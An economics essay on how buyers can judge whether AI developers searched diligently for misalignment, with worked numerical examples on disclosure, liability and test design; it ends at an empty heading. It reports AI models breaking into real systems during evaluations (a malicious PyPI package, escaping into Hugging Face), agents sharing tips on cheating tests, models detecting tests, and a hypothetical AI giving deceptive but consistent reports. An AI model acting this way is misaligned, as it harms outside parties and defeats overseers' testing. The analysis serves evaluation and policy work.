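# Reputation for Testing Effort When AI Developers Cannot Tell Whether Their Models Are Misaligned

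## What is hidden when the seller does not know either

Developers that sell access to large AI models often cannot tell before the sale whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it tends to pursue aims or take actions they did not intend. A buyer may worry that the developer is hiding a known problem, but also that it did not search carefully, since a developer that barely looked can truthfully say it found nothing. The buyer therefore needs to judge the developer's diligence, which is how hard, how widely and how competently it searched for misalignment before selling or using the model. Corporate customers, insurers, certifiers and officials all face this problem, and economists have studied similar problems since 1970.

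A case from 2026 illustrates what misalignment can look like and how long it can go unnoticed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, regularly tests how well they can break into computer systems. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model registered an account on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this break-in and two others, the earliest from April.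 Anthropic found all three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 old test runs because a rival, OpenAI, had just disclosed a similar accident. Neither the contractor that built the tests nor the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

For about three months, Anthropic would have sincerely but wrongly answered "no" if asked whether its models had broken into a real company during testing.

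### Used cars, with and without a knowing seller

The standard theory of hidden quality assumes that the seller knows the quality of what they are selling. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Nobody knows whether a new car is good. After driving it for a while, the owner has a fair idea, but a buyer still cannot tell, so good and bad used cars sell for the same price. Owners of good cars cannot get what their cars are worth, so they keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars for sale, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

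Akerlof's example shows that this can stop all trade. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. At any price *p* of 2 or less, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. The average car on offer is then worth 3/2 × *p*/2, or 3*p*/4, to a buyer, which is less than *p*. At prices above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car therefore sells at any price. Economists call this problem, which arises when the seller knows the quality of the good and the buyer does not, adverse selection. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's economics prize, judged Akerlof's article probably the most important single contribution to its literature.

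Akerlof then supposes that owners don't know the quality of their own cars either, a state called symmetric ignorance. Each owner knows only that cars average a quality of 1, and will sell for anything above 1. Buyers know the same and will pay up to 3/2. Every car trades, as long as the buyers have enough money, and each sale creates half a unit of value on average. The result still holds if some cars are more likely to be good than others, provided that owner and buyer have the same estimate for each car. Some buyers will still get a lemon, but they weren't cheated, because the price already allowed for that risk and the seller knew no more than they did.

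If no test for misalignment existed, the market for AI models would look roughly like this, with each model selling at its average value. But two of Akerlof's simplifications matter more for AI than for cars. He deliberately assumed that traders were risk-neutral to keep the algebra simple, whereas a hospital or bank that fears a rare disaster would pay less than the average value. He also left out harm to third parties, which matters less for cars because a lemon hurts mainly its buyer. The security company whose scanner ran the PyPI package had no part in Anthropic's test, and no price agreed between a developer and its customers would have allowed for the company's loss.

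### Once the seller can look

Tests for misalignment take time and money and catch only some problems, and the developer runs most of them where the buyer cannot see them. This creates moral hazard, which arises when one party takes a costly action that the other cannot observe.

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) combines adverse selection and moral hazard in one small economic model of AI agents that hire themselves out as workers. A worker has a type θ (how able it is) and chooses an action *a* (how much effort it makes), and the client sees neither. The hidden θ produces adverse selection and the hidden *a* produces moral hazard. The worker is also unsure of its own θ, and can run costly private experiments that each return a noisy signal about it. The same notation can describe a developer, with θ as whether its model is misaligned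 and *a* as its search for misalignment. At the outset neither the developer nor the buyer knows θ, so the developer has no private knowledge of it to conceal yet. But the buyer cannot see how many records the developer chooses to read, which situations it tries or when it stops. Unless buyers can tell a well-searched model from a neglected one, the two will sell for the same price.

The ignorance does not stay symmetric. The worker in Zhang and colleagues' model generally ends up with a more accurate view of itself than the market has, because it has seen its own experiments. A developer that searches likewise learns things that the buyer does not know.

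*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) models a firm that initially knows only the distribution of harm, *h*, that products like its own may cause. The firm can pay a cost *k* to learn its own product's *h*. Consumers cannot observe *h*, *k*, or whether the firm has paid. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that learns its product is fairly safe publishes the fact and charges more. A firm that gets bad news stays silent, so the search for information brings back adverse selection.

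In earlier models, which Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981, buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence. When everybody knows that sellers know their own quality, the best seller discloses it, the best of those still silent then has reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. It stalls when learning costs money, because buyers then cannot tell a silent firm that found bad news from one that never tested.

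A developer that finds misalignment and stays silent is harder to identify when many other developers never test. Suppose that 100 developers have one model each, 20 of the models are misaligned, and the test never errs. If a representative 50 developers run the test, 10 find misalignment and stay silent, and 40 publish a clean result. The 60 silent developers, 50 of which never tested, hold all 20 misaligned models, so a silent developer's model has a one in three chance of being misaligned. If a representative 90 run the test instead, only 28 stay silent, 18 of which found misalignment, and the chance rises to about 71 percent. To interpret a developer's silence, a buyer therefore has to estimate how likely that developer was to have tested.

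A legal duty to disclose would stop firms from hiding what they find, since a firm could then stay silent only if it had not looked. But Polinsky and Shavell find that firms under such a duty look less.

A firm in their model learns *h* exactly and can prove it to consumers, but an AI developer usually has a null result, a report that testing found no misalignment. A thorough search of an aligned model can produce a null result, but so can a weak search of a misaligned one. Even good news from a developer is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how thorough the search was.

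### Sorting the facts that matter

Before judging a developer's effort, a buyer can sort the facts it cares about by whether the developer knows them or could find them out. The developer already knows some, and for these the issue is disclosure. It would learn others if it looked, and for these the issue is diligence. No current method can uncover the rest, however open or diligent the developer is.

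In the German wiki episode, OpenAI already knew the fact that was hidden from buyers. For roughly two months in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) used a nearly dormant German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was running on them. Outside researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. OpenAI said that the episode resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such things. A duty to disclose might have helped a buyer here, whereas more testing by OpenAI would not have. The existing duty is limited, however. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models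 deemed to pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the worst, but the reports go to the EU's AI Office rather than to buyers. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when. No American law required OpenAI to report the episode.

Anthropic again provides an example of a fact that a developer could learn by looking. In August, while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the company found a set of test runs with internet access that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI agent's search in July because the volume was large and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged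 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Evidence of the fourth had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. A buyer who had demanded full disclosure on the first of August would have received an honest answer that listed only three incidents. To have any chance of learning about the fourth, the buyer would have had to ask which records the search had covered and how the company had chosen them.

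Buyers would most like to know how a model will behave across everything its users will do with it. Anthropic calls it an open research problem to build alignment tests that give a representative picture of a model in deployment. The problem is harder because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Researchers at OpenAI write that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Effort before release cannot reveal those failures, though developers can catch them sooner by putting in effort afterwards.

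*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) gives an example of misalignment that no available check would expose. A hospital knows that a treatment helps 40 percent of its patients. It gives an AI an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent, and asks how the attribute relates to need for the treatment. Suppose the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. A misaligned AI can report that nobody in the smaller group needs it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the report agrees with everything the hospital knows. The hospital then treats the 60 percent who do not need it and nobody who does. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out 1 percent of them, a bad report can lead to the wrong treatment of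 at most 1 percent. When facts about a model are out of reach, a buyer can do much the same by restricting what the model may do or by not buying it for that purpose.

Some cases are hard to sort this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers OpenAI's own technical report on the July accident, in which its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. If nobody opened the log containing a warning, the company was not diligent enough, but if an engineer read the warning and did not act on it, the company knew. A buyer can't tell these cases apart from outside, so they have to ask who saw which warnings and when.

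What a developer knows about its models also changes. Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would act as it did, but the company says it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds. The lack of warning therefore may not reflect a limit of the science, and Anthropic has since added such an exercise. When a developer says that no method could have found a problem, it is sometimes right, but a developer that had not thought of the test would say the same, so a buyer should ask what the developer tried. Even after finding an incident, a developer may not know what it means. In July Anthropic judged its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By September, after re-running the models from chosen points with altered evidence and examining their internal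 activity, it had concluded that the incidents showed two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it had been too quick to accept the models' own statements about what they believed.

### The case that the lemons problem still dominates

A reader could accept all of this and still think it secondary. On this view, developers know far more than their customers and already have most of what a buyer needs in their files, so focusing on what they have yet to discover is too lenient on them.

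Events in 2026 give this view plenty of support. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of misbehaviour. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the earliest case dated from October 2025 and that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. OpenAI described its past disclosures as "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and said that it had often waited until it could collate several cases. The new framework may not close the gap between what OpenAI knows and what it publishes. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six and twelve business days for simpler cases but no fixed timetable for complex ones,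 and OpenAI decides what to publish. Anthropic has also kept some information private. When METR reviewed one of its risk reports in 2025, METR saw an unredacted internal review and unpublished test data, and could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions.

*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows theoretically that a duty to disclose no longer produces the best outcome when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, as they often do. An AI developer has watched its model through months of training. If the developer suspects a problem with some behaviour, it may decide not to test for it, and its later ignorance then results partly from what it already knew.

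In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) treat the AI market as a lemons market and test it on people. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds, and in each round could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing the systems' accuracy scores, while still withholding a second score for data quality, improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. This is good evidence for disclosure when sellers have the relevant information. It is little help in judging whether the bigger problem is sellers withholding what they know or not knowing, because the experimenters fixed each system's quality in advance and only had to decide whether to show it. They also left alignment out of their measure of quality.

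The public record cannot show how much of what buyers are missing is concealed and how much nobody has found. It probably overrepresents concealment, because employees who know of a concealed incident can talk to Reuters, while an incident that nobody has looked for has no witnesses. Anthropic's four incidents would not be counted as either if the company had not gone back to its old transcripts. The lemons view does seem right that a buyer should start by asking a developer to state in writing what it already knows, since asking is easy and the answer can be held against the developer later. But if the developer answers "nothing to report", the buyer still needs to know how likely it was to have looked, as with the 60 silent firms, or the 28.

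## Why a developer may look less hard than buyers want

How likely a developer is to have looked for misalignment depends partly on what it earns by looking. A developer can lose money by testing a model carefully even when its customers would gladly pay for that testing. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

### The price of a test that nobody sees

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and neither the developer nor the buyer knows whether it is. An aligned model is worth 100 to the buyer, and a misaligned one costs the buyer 400. If the developer can charge the model's average value to the buyer, an untested model sells for 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

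The developer can also run a test for 10. The test never raises a false alarm, and its detection probability, the chance that it catches a misaligned model, is 80 percent. The developer withholds any model that fails and earns nothing from it. Out of every 100 models, 90 are aligned and pass, 2 are misaligned and pass, and 8 fail. A buyer who trusts a pass will pay (90 × 100 − 2 × 400)/92, or 89.1. Since 92 percent of models pass, the developer takes in 82 per model on average and keeps 72 after paying for the test, which is 22 more than it would make by selling untested models. The 22 is the expected loss of 32 that testing spares buyers (8 percent of 400), which they pay for through a higher price, minus the 10 spent on the test.

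Now suppose the buyer cannot see the test and gets only a report that the developer found nothing. A developer that skips the test can issue the same report and sell every model for 89.1. It makes 17.1 more than it would by testing, because it saves the 10 that the test costs and earns another 7.1 by selling the 8 percent of models that the test would have taken off the market.

Buyers can also work out that the developer earns more by skipping the test, so they stop paying extra for a report of "nothing found", and the price falls back to 50. The market cannot settle with only some developers testing either. If half of them tested, a pass would be worth 68.75, but a developer that tested would keep only 53.25 of that on average, while one that skipped the test would keep it all. At any price, testing costs the developer 10 plus 8 percent of its sales, and it would still lose those sales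 if the test were free.

Buyers break even here, since they pay 50 for something worth 50 on average. The developer loses, because it could have made 72 if it could have proved that it tested. It would pay up to 22 per model for proof that buyers would accept.

Real buyers may be less suspicious than those in the example. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory experiment in which people with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the recipients were not sceptical enough when nothing was disclosed, at least without repeated feedback. If buyers of AI models are as trusting when a developer shows no proof of a pass, the price stays above 50 and developers that skip the test keep the difference. These buyers may get feedback slowly, because misalignment can take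 months to come to light.

The example also makes developers look more careless than they are, because it assumes that a developer loses nothing when it releases a misaligned model. In practice, a bad model may damage the developer's own systems, bring lawsuits or drive away later customers. Suppose the developer loses *L* whenever it sells a misaligned model at a price *P*. Testing then pays if 0.08 × (*L* − *P*) is more than 10, so *L* must exceed *P* by more than 125. At a price of 89.1, a developer that stands to lose more than about 214 will test even when nobody is watching. This helps explain why AI companies run large testing programmes. But buyers usually can't see how much a developer has at stake. The threshold also rises with the price, and buyers pay more when they trust a developer's passes, so the developer then gives up more by withholding a model.

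### How a duty to disclose affects testing

Since at least the early 1980s, economists have studied sellers who decide whether to test their products. Most asked whether sellers test less when the law forces them to disclose what they find. They disagree about whether sellers test too little or too much, mainly because they make different assumptions.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, find that, paradoxically, a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. As Polinsky and Shavell point out, testing is free in this model. Buyers know this, so when disclosure is voluntary they treat silence as bad news, and unravelling pushes every seller to test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, a seller with a result would have to publish it, so silence can only mean that the seller has not tested. Buyers then have no reason to think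 a silent seller's product is worse than average, so the seller can safely choose not to test.

Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, considers tests that are sometimes inconclusive. A firm with a bad result can then label its product "quality unknown", and buyers can rarely show otherwise. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a quarter of tests are inconclusive. By Golding's formula, firms conceal any result below 1/3. Half of the "quality unknown" products then have inconclusive tests and an average quality of 1/2, while the other half have concealed bad results and an average quality of 1/6. The average across both groups is 1/3, so a firm gains by publishing only results above 1/3. When Golding makes testing costly, firms never test too little and may test too much.

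That is close to the opposite of the worked example, and *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, the seller and buyer start with the same information, testing costs money, and the seller has all the bargaining power. The price therefore gives the seller the full value of any useful information it discloses. If the seller must disclose its results, it gains exactly what society gains from testing, so it tests the right amount. If disclosure is voluntary, the seller has a further reason to test, because it can disclose good results and withhold bad ones. Withholding bad results makes money for the seller but creates no value, so voluntary disclosure leads to too much testing.

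*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* uses the example of a house that may have water under its foundations. The numbers here are added to illustrate Shavell's reasoning. Suppose the house is worth 100 if the ground is dry and nothing if it is wet, the odds are even, and a survey costs 10. Suppose also that nobody would act differently on learning the answer, so the survey is a waste of money. If sellers must disclose what they find, a seller gets 50 on average with or without a survey, and so doesn't pay for one. If sellers may keep quiet, one who finds dry ground gets 100, and one who finds water says nothing and gets the 50 that buyers pay for an unsurveyed house. That averages 75, or 65 after paying for the survey. But every seller can do the same, so buyers come to assume that a silent seller has found water. All the sellers end up paying for surveys and keeping 40 on average, instead of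 the 50 they would have kept if none had done a survey.

Surveys are often useful because an owner who knows that the ground is dry can put up an office building, and one who finds water can fix the problem. A test for misalignment is also useful if the developer acts on it. In the worked example, it prevents losses of 32 at a cost of 10. Shavell identifies the danger that sellers will pay for tests whose only purpose is a flattering result. Some of the scores that AI companies advertise have this problem, but a search for misalignment is less likely to, because it mostly turns up things that a developer would prefer not to advertise.

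Polinsky and Shavell later dropped the assumption that sellers capture everything that buyers gain. In their model, each firm sets one price for many customers who value the product differently, so customers keep part of the benefit of better information. They calculate that when demand is linear and disclosure is mandatory, learning the risk is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. Firms therefore test too little under a duty to disclose. Letting firms keep quiet raises the reward for testing, both because they can hide bad results and because a firm that never tested earns less than it would under a duty to disclose. Buyers suspect such a firm of hiding something, and it can escape that suspicion only by testing and getting a good result.

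Developers have more reason to test if they can keep bad results private, but buyers then hear only the good results of the extra testing. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and they could not find a simple condition that decides between them. Using their work to argue for or against AI disclosure laws would require an estimate of how much more developers would test if they could stay silent about the results, and nobody has such an estimate.

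*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* considers owners who know something about their houses before any survey. Where the main use of a survey is to show what needs repair, a duty to disclose leads owners of sounder houses to survey too much, because they want buyers to see that their houses are better than the rest. Owners who suspect a water problem don't survey at all, so that buyers can't tell their houses from the others. A developer that suspects a problem with its model has the same reason not to test for it.

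The same paper points out that if a buyer asks whether the seller has looked and found something bad, and the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory. Demanding a written statement of known problems is still sensible, but it may therefore also give the developer a reason to know less next time.

Heavier penalties don't reliably fix this. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate it had before the sale. The seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of getting caught increases, probably because buyers will pay a silent seller more if they may collect damages later.

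### When the developer pays for the harm

Liability for harm works differently from a duty to disclose, and its effect depends on the kind of liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the required care at the best level, and that the rule covers how the firm makes the product. Firms then take that much care and never have to pay. Buyers still bear the harm, so the firm has the same reasons to test as it would with no liability. The result might change if courts counted poor testing as negligence, but they would then have to judge how hard the developer had looked, as buyers do now.

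Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they stop caring what the firm discloses, and it no longer matters whether disclosure is voluntary or mandatory. But the firm now cares a great deal about what its product will do.

Strict liability changes the worked example. A misaligned model leaves the buyer 500 worse off than an aligned one, so full compensation is 500. A buyer promised that compensation will pay 100 for any model, tested or not. A developer that skips the test earns 100 and expects to pay out 50, which leaves 50. If it tests, it collects 100 for the 92 percent of models that pass, pays 500 for the 2 percent that are misaligned but pass anyway, and spends 10 on the test. That leaves an expected 72, the same as when buyers could see the test and trusted it, even though buyers here can't see it.

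This is the most encouraging result in the theory for a buyer who can't observe testing, but it holds only if the developer can afford to pay and someone can trace the harm to the model. Polinsky and Shavell add that buyers who are promised full compensation have little reason to be careful, and suggest denying compensation to any buyer who fails to take reasonable precautions. Under that rule, the firm wants buyers to know about even serious risks so that they guard against them. Without the rule, a hospital promised full compensation might give a model more access to its systems than it otherwise would.

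### Searching in secret

Buyers in the worked example would like to watch the developer test. Economists who study secret searches have found cases where watching backfires.

In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang 2022), a seller can gather any evidence it likes about its product, with more detailed evidence costing more, and can then pay a third party to certify what it found. The buyer either watches the search (overt gathering) or doesn't (covert gathering), and the paper finds that the buyer never does better by watching. Gathering evidence costs money, and the seller cannot expect it to raise the price on average, because good and bad findings balance out. When the buyer is watching, the seller therefore does best to learn nothing, and its silence isn't suspicious because the buyer can see that it learned nothing. When the buyer isn't watching, the seller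 cannot convince anyone that it hasn't looked. If evidence and certification are cheap enough, it looks anyway and gets any good news certified, so the buyer learns something.

Despite this result, buyers of AI models have reason to ask about tests. Whitmeyer and Zhang's seller can prove good news even if it searched in secret, and nothing it learns changes the product. The developer in the worked example has no such proof, and its test improves the models on sale because it withholds the ones that fail. For these reasons, it earns 22 more when buyers can watch. Part of the result probably carries over, though, because a developer that has to show buyers every search may avoid starting searches whose results it fears.

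Secrecy also affects which test a seller picks. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who initially knows no more than the buyers and privately picks from a menu of tests. Any test may fail to give a verifiable result, so a seller who gets a bad result can pretend to have got none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes the result.

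DeMarzo and colleagues show that sellers prefer more accurate tests and tests that are more likely to give an answer, which is good for buyers. But sellers also tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass. What a silent seller can charge depends only on the results that sellers hide, so extra detail about good results doesn't help a seller, and a plain pass may cost less to get. The seller would also set the pass mark where a product that just passes is worth no more than a silent seller's. Buyers would learn more from a higher mark, because products that barely pass are more like the ones that fail than the others that pass. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator could help by setting a minimum standard. In an extension of the model where some sellers privately expect to do well, those sellers choose harder tests to set themselves apart.

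A developer that volunteers for a hard test probably expects to pass it, so a buyer could learn something about the developer from its choice of test. This works only if the buyer can tell a hard test from an easy one. In the economists' model, publishing the result reveals the test, but an AI developer can publish the name of a test without saying how many situations it tried, how long it spent or how many transcripts anybody read.

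### Why a null result is cheap

In most of these models, a seller with good news has evidence of it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a firm could publish its test results and have a reputable independent body vouch for them. For misalignment, most hard evidence is of bad news. A transcript of a model breaking into a company's network proves that there is a problem, but no transcript can prove that a model is aligned. A developer with an aligned model can only report that its tests found no problem, and a weak test can easily produce the same result.

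Suppose that such a test costs 1 and catches only 10 percent of misaligned models. The odds that an untested model is misaligned are 1 to 9, so if the test raises no false alarms, 99 of every 100 models pass. A null result multiplies those odds by the chance that the test would miss a misaligned model. That chance is 0.2 for the strong test in the worked example, which lowers the odds to 1 to 45. For the weak test it is 0.9, and the odds fall only to 1 to 10. A buyer who knew how weak the test was would pay 54.5 for a model that passed it, compared with 89.1 for a model that passed the strong test.

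But both developers can truthfully say that they tested the model for misalignment and found none. If buyers pay 89.1 for a model with that claim, the developer with the weak test makes 87.2 per model, while the one with the strong test makes 72. A law against lying would stop developers from inventing tests, as would a rule that every developer must run some test, but neither would stop them from running weak ones. Once buyers realized this, developers would run the weak test and make 53.

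This is why the research on disclosure doesn't carry over directly to misalignment. Unravelling needs a result that worse sellers cannot match, but worse developers can easily match a null result. The sellers Golding and Shavell describe test too much because they hope to find good news they can prove. If nobody can tell a thorough null result from a lazy one, a developer gains little from testing thoroughly. The choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure also matters less than it did for Polinsky and Shavell, since a developer that ran a weak test and found nothing has no bad result to hide under either rule.

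In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms that never tested would like to prove it, so that buyers don't suspect them of hiding bad news. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this, because an auditor can't find out whether a firm secretly knows something. They allow that a government might, because it can compel testimony under oath. A diligent AI developer wants to prove that it did look. This should be easier, because a search leaves records of the transcripts that people read and the situations that they tried.

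### Harm to people outside the sale

So far the buyer has borne all the harm from a misaligned model. Suppose that such a model also does 600 of harm to outsiders, such as the security company in the PyPI incident. An untested model still sells for 50, but its expected harm to outsiders is 60, so the sale suits the buyer and the developer but leaves the world worse off by 10.

Letting buyers watch the testing would not fully solve this. Suppose the developer could raise its detection probability from 80 to 90 percent by spending another 6. Catching one more misaligned model in every 100 is worth 4 per model to buyers and 6 to outsiders, so the extra testing is worth 10 in all. But buyers will pay only the 4 it is worth to them, so the developer won't spend 6 on it.

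*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this problem, using a model that first appeared in a 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. A single developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or first try it out on a limited group of users, which is called beta testing. A larger group gives the developer a better chance of learning how harmful the system is. The system may harm its users, and they are willing to pay less for it as a result. It may also harm everybody else. This wider harm grows with the number of users but doesn't affect the price, and the developer takes into account only its own small share of it.

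In the 2025 version, Guerreiro and colleagues work out when the developer would release the system straight away, and when a planner who counts everyone's losses would. In a population of 99 people plus the developer, with a system worth 50 to each user after allowing for expected harm to that user, the planner would release it to everyone only if each extra user was expected to cause each person harm of no more than 0.5. The developer would do so at anything up to 50. Between those two figures, the developer sells to everyone when it ought to try the system on a small group first. It tests too little because most of the harm falls on people who aren't paying it. Concealment plays no part, since the results of beta testing are public in this model.

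The obvious remedy is to make developers pay for harm to outsiders after it happens. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this works if the developer and society agree about the risk. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects to pay less and takes too much risk. In the worked example, a developer liable for all the harm, 500 to the buyer and 600 to outsiders, may still skip the test. If it believes that only 1 percent of its models are misaligned, it expects the test to save it just 8 per model, which is less than the test costs. The encouraging result about strict liability therefore depends on the developer being realistic about its own models.

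Charging in advance for the expected harm has a different problem. To set the right charge, a regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and a developer can lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator decide directly. It would either allow immediate release or order a beta test of a set size, then approve the system or have it withdrawn after seeing the results. In their model, this gives the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. But the regulator must be able to see and trust the results. If it had only the developer's own null result, it would be in no better position than a buyer.

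Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as a real case of a developer choosing to beta test. The case fits their model's prediction that developers will beta test when the risk looks high enough, but it is not evidence about the middling risks where they expect developers to test too little. In a beta test, unlike a laboratory test, real people use the system while the developer learns about it. When the planner and the developer in their model would both beta test, the planner chooses fewer users because the test itself can harm outsiders.

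## Measuring how hard the developer looked

A null result lowers the chance that a model is misaligned, and lowers it more when the search is more likely to detect misalignment. In the worked example, where 10 percent of models are misaligned, a model that passes a test that catches 80 percent of misaligned models still has a 2.2 percent chance of being misaligned. If the test catches only 30 percent, the chance is 7.2 percent.

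If a model starts with a chance *m* of being misaligned and the search has detection probability *d*, a null result leaves a chance of *m*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *md*). For a starting chance of 10 percent:

| Detection probability | Models that pass, out of 100 | Misaligned models among them | Chance that a passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 30% | 97 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 80% | 92 | 2 | 2.2% |
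| 95% | 90.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |

A buyer who wants the chance of misalignment below 1 percent needs a search that catches about 91 percent of misaligned models. A buyer who can't tell whether the developer ran the 80 percent search or the 30 percent one, and thinks them equally likely, can use the average of 55 percent, which leaves a 4.8 percent chance. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so a buyer who thinks 30 percent of such models are misaligned still faces a 7.9 percent chance after the 80 percent search finds nothing.

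### From effort to detection

A developer can easily report how many hours its staff spent on testing, what the testing cost or how many pages it wrote about the results. How much these inputs improve detection depends on what each hour or test could have found. If each test has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a problem, 1,000 independent tests will expose it 63 percent of the time and 3,000 will do so 95 percent of the time, but even 3 million tests will miss a problem that none of them can expose. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise like the one in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems, so running its existing exercises ten times as often would probably have given no more warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but its length doesn't measure how likely the company's tests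 were to find anything.

A search catches misalignment only if it includes a situation in which the model would misbehave, the model does misbehave when tested, and a reviewer recognises the misbehaviour. Coverage determines how likely the search is to include such a situation. Whether the model then misbehaves depends on how realistic the test is, how many times the developer runs it, and how hard the developer tries to draw out bad behaviour (elicitation). The review's sensitivity is the chance that the reviewer recognises misbehaviour in the material examined.

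The detection probability is the product of the three chances. Suppose a search has an 80 percent chance of including the right situation, the model misbehaves there in half of such searches, and reviewers recognise the misbehaviour 75 percent of the time. The detection probability is then 30 percent. More hours of reading could raise it to at most 40 percent, the figure for perfect reviewers.

### What clean tests can rule out

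Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails in at most 1 task in 1,000. Over a million deployed tasks, that still allows for 1,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million tasks would take 3 million clean tests.

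The 95 percent means that a model with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would fail at least once in 3,000 tests at least 95 percent of the time. It isn't the probability that the model is safe. The true failure rate could be far below 1 in 1,000, or zero.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble the tasks users will set, that they are independent, and that reviewers notice every failure. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 2,000 per million tasks. A lack of independence can raise it much more. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 situations repeated 100 times each, and the model always fails in some situations and never in others. The developer has then made only 30 independent checks, and the limit is about 1 in 10, or 100,000 failures per million tasks. A buyer should therefore ask how many different situations the developer tested, as well as how many tests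 it ran.

Repeated runs are still useful, because models don't always act the same way twice. In one of the break-ins Anthropic investigated, an internal research model realised it was on the real internet and stopped its attack. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points along the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. A tester who had seen only the original run would have recorded that the model stops.

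The length of a run matters too. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the run that led to the PyPI break-in. It settled on its plan within the first 70 actions but published the malicious package only after about 1,400. A test that stopped at 1,000 actions would have ended before publication, although a reviewer who read the model's reasoning could have seen the plan.

Anthropic's replays of the same run also show how much a result can depend on how a test is written. In some replays, the company inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder came right before its next step, and in 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A developer whose tests always included a reminder right before the model acted could truthfully report that its model usually stays in bounds,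 even if the model would not do so without one.

### Anthropic's widening search

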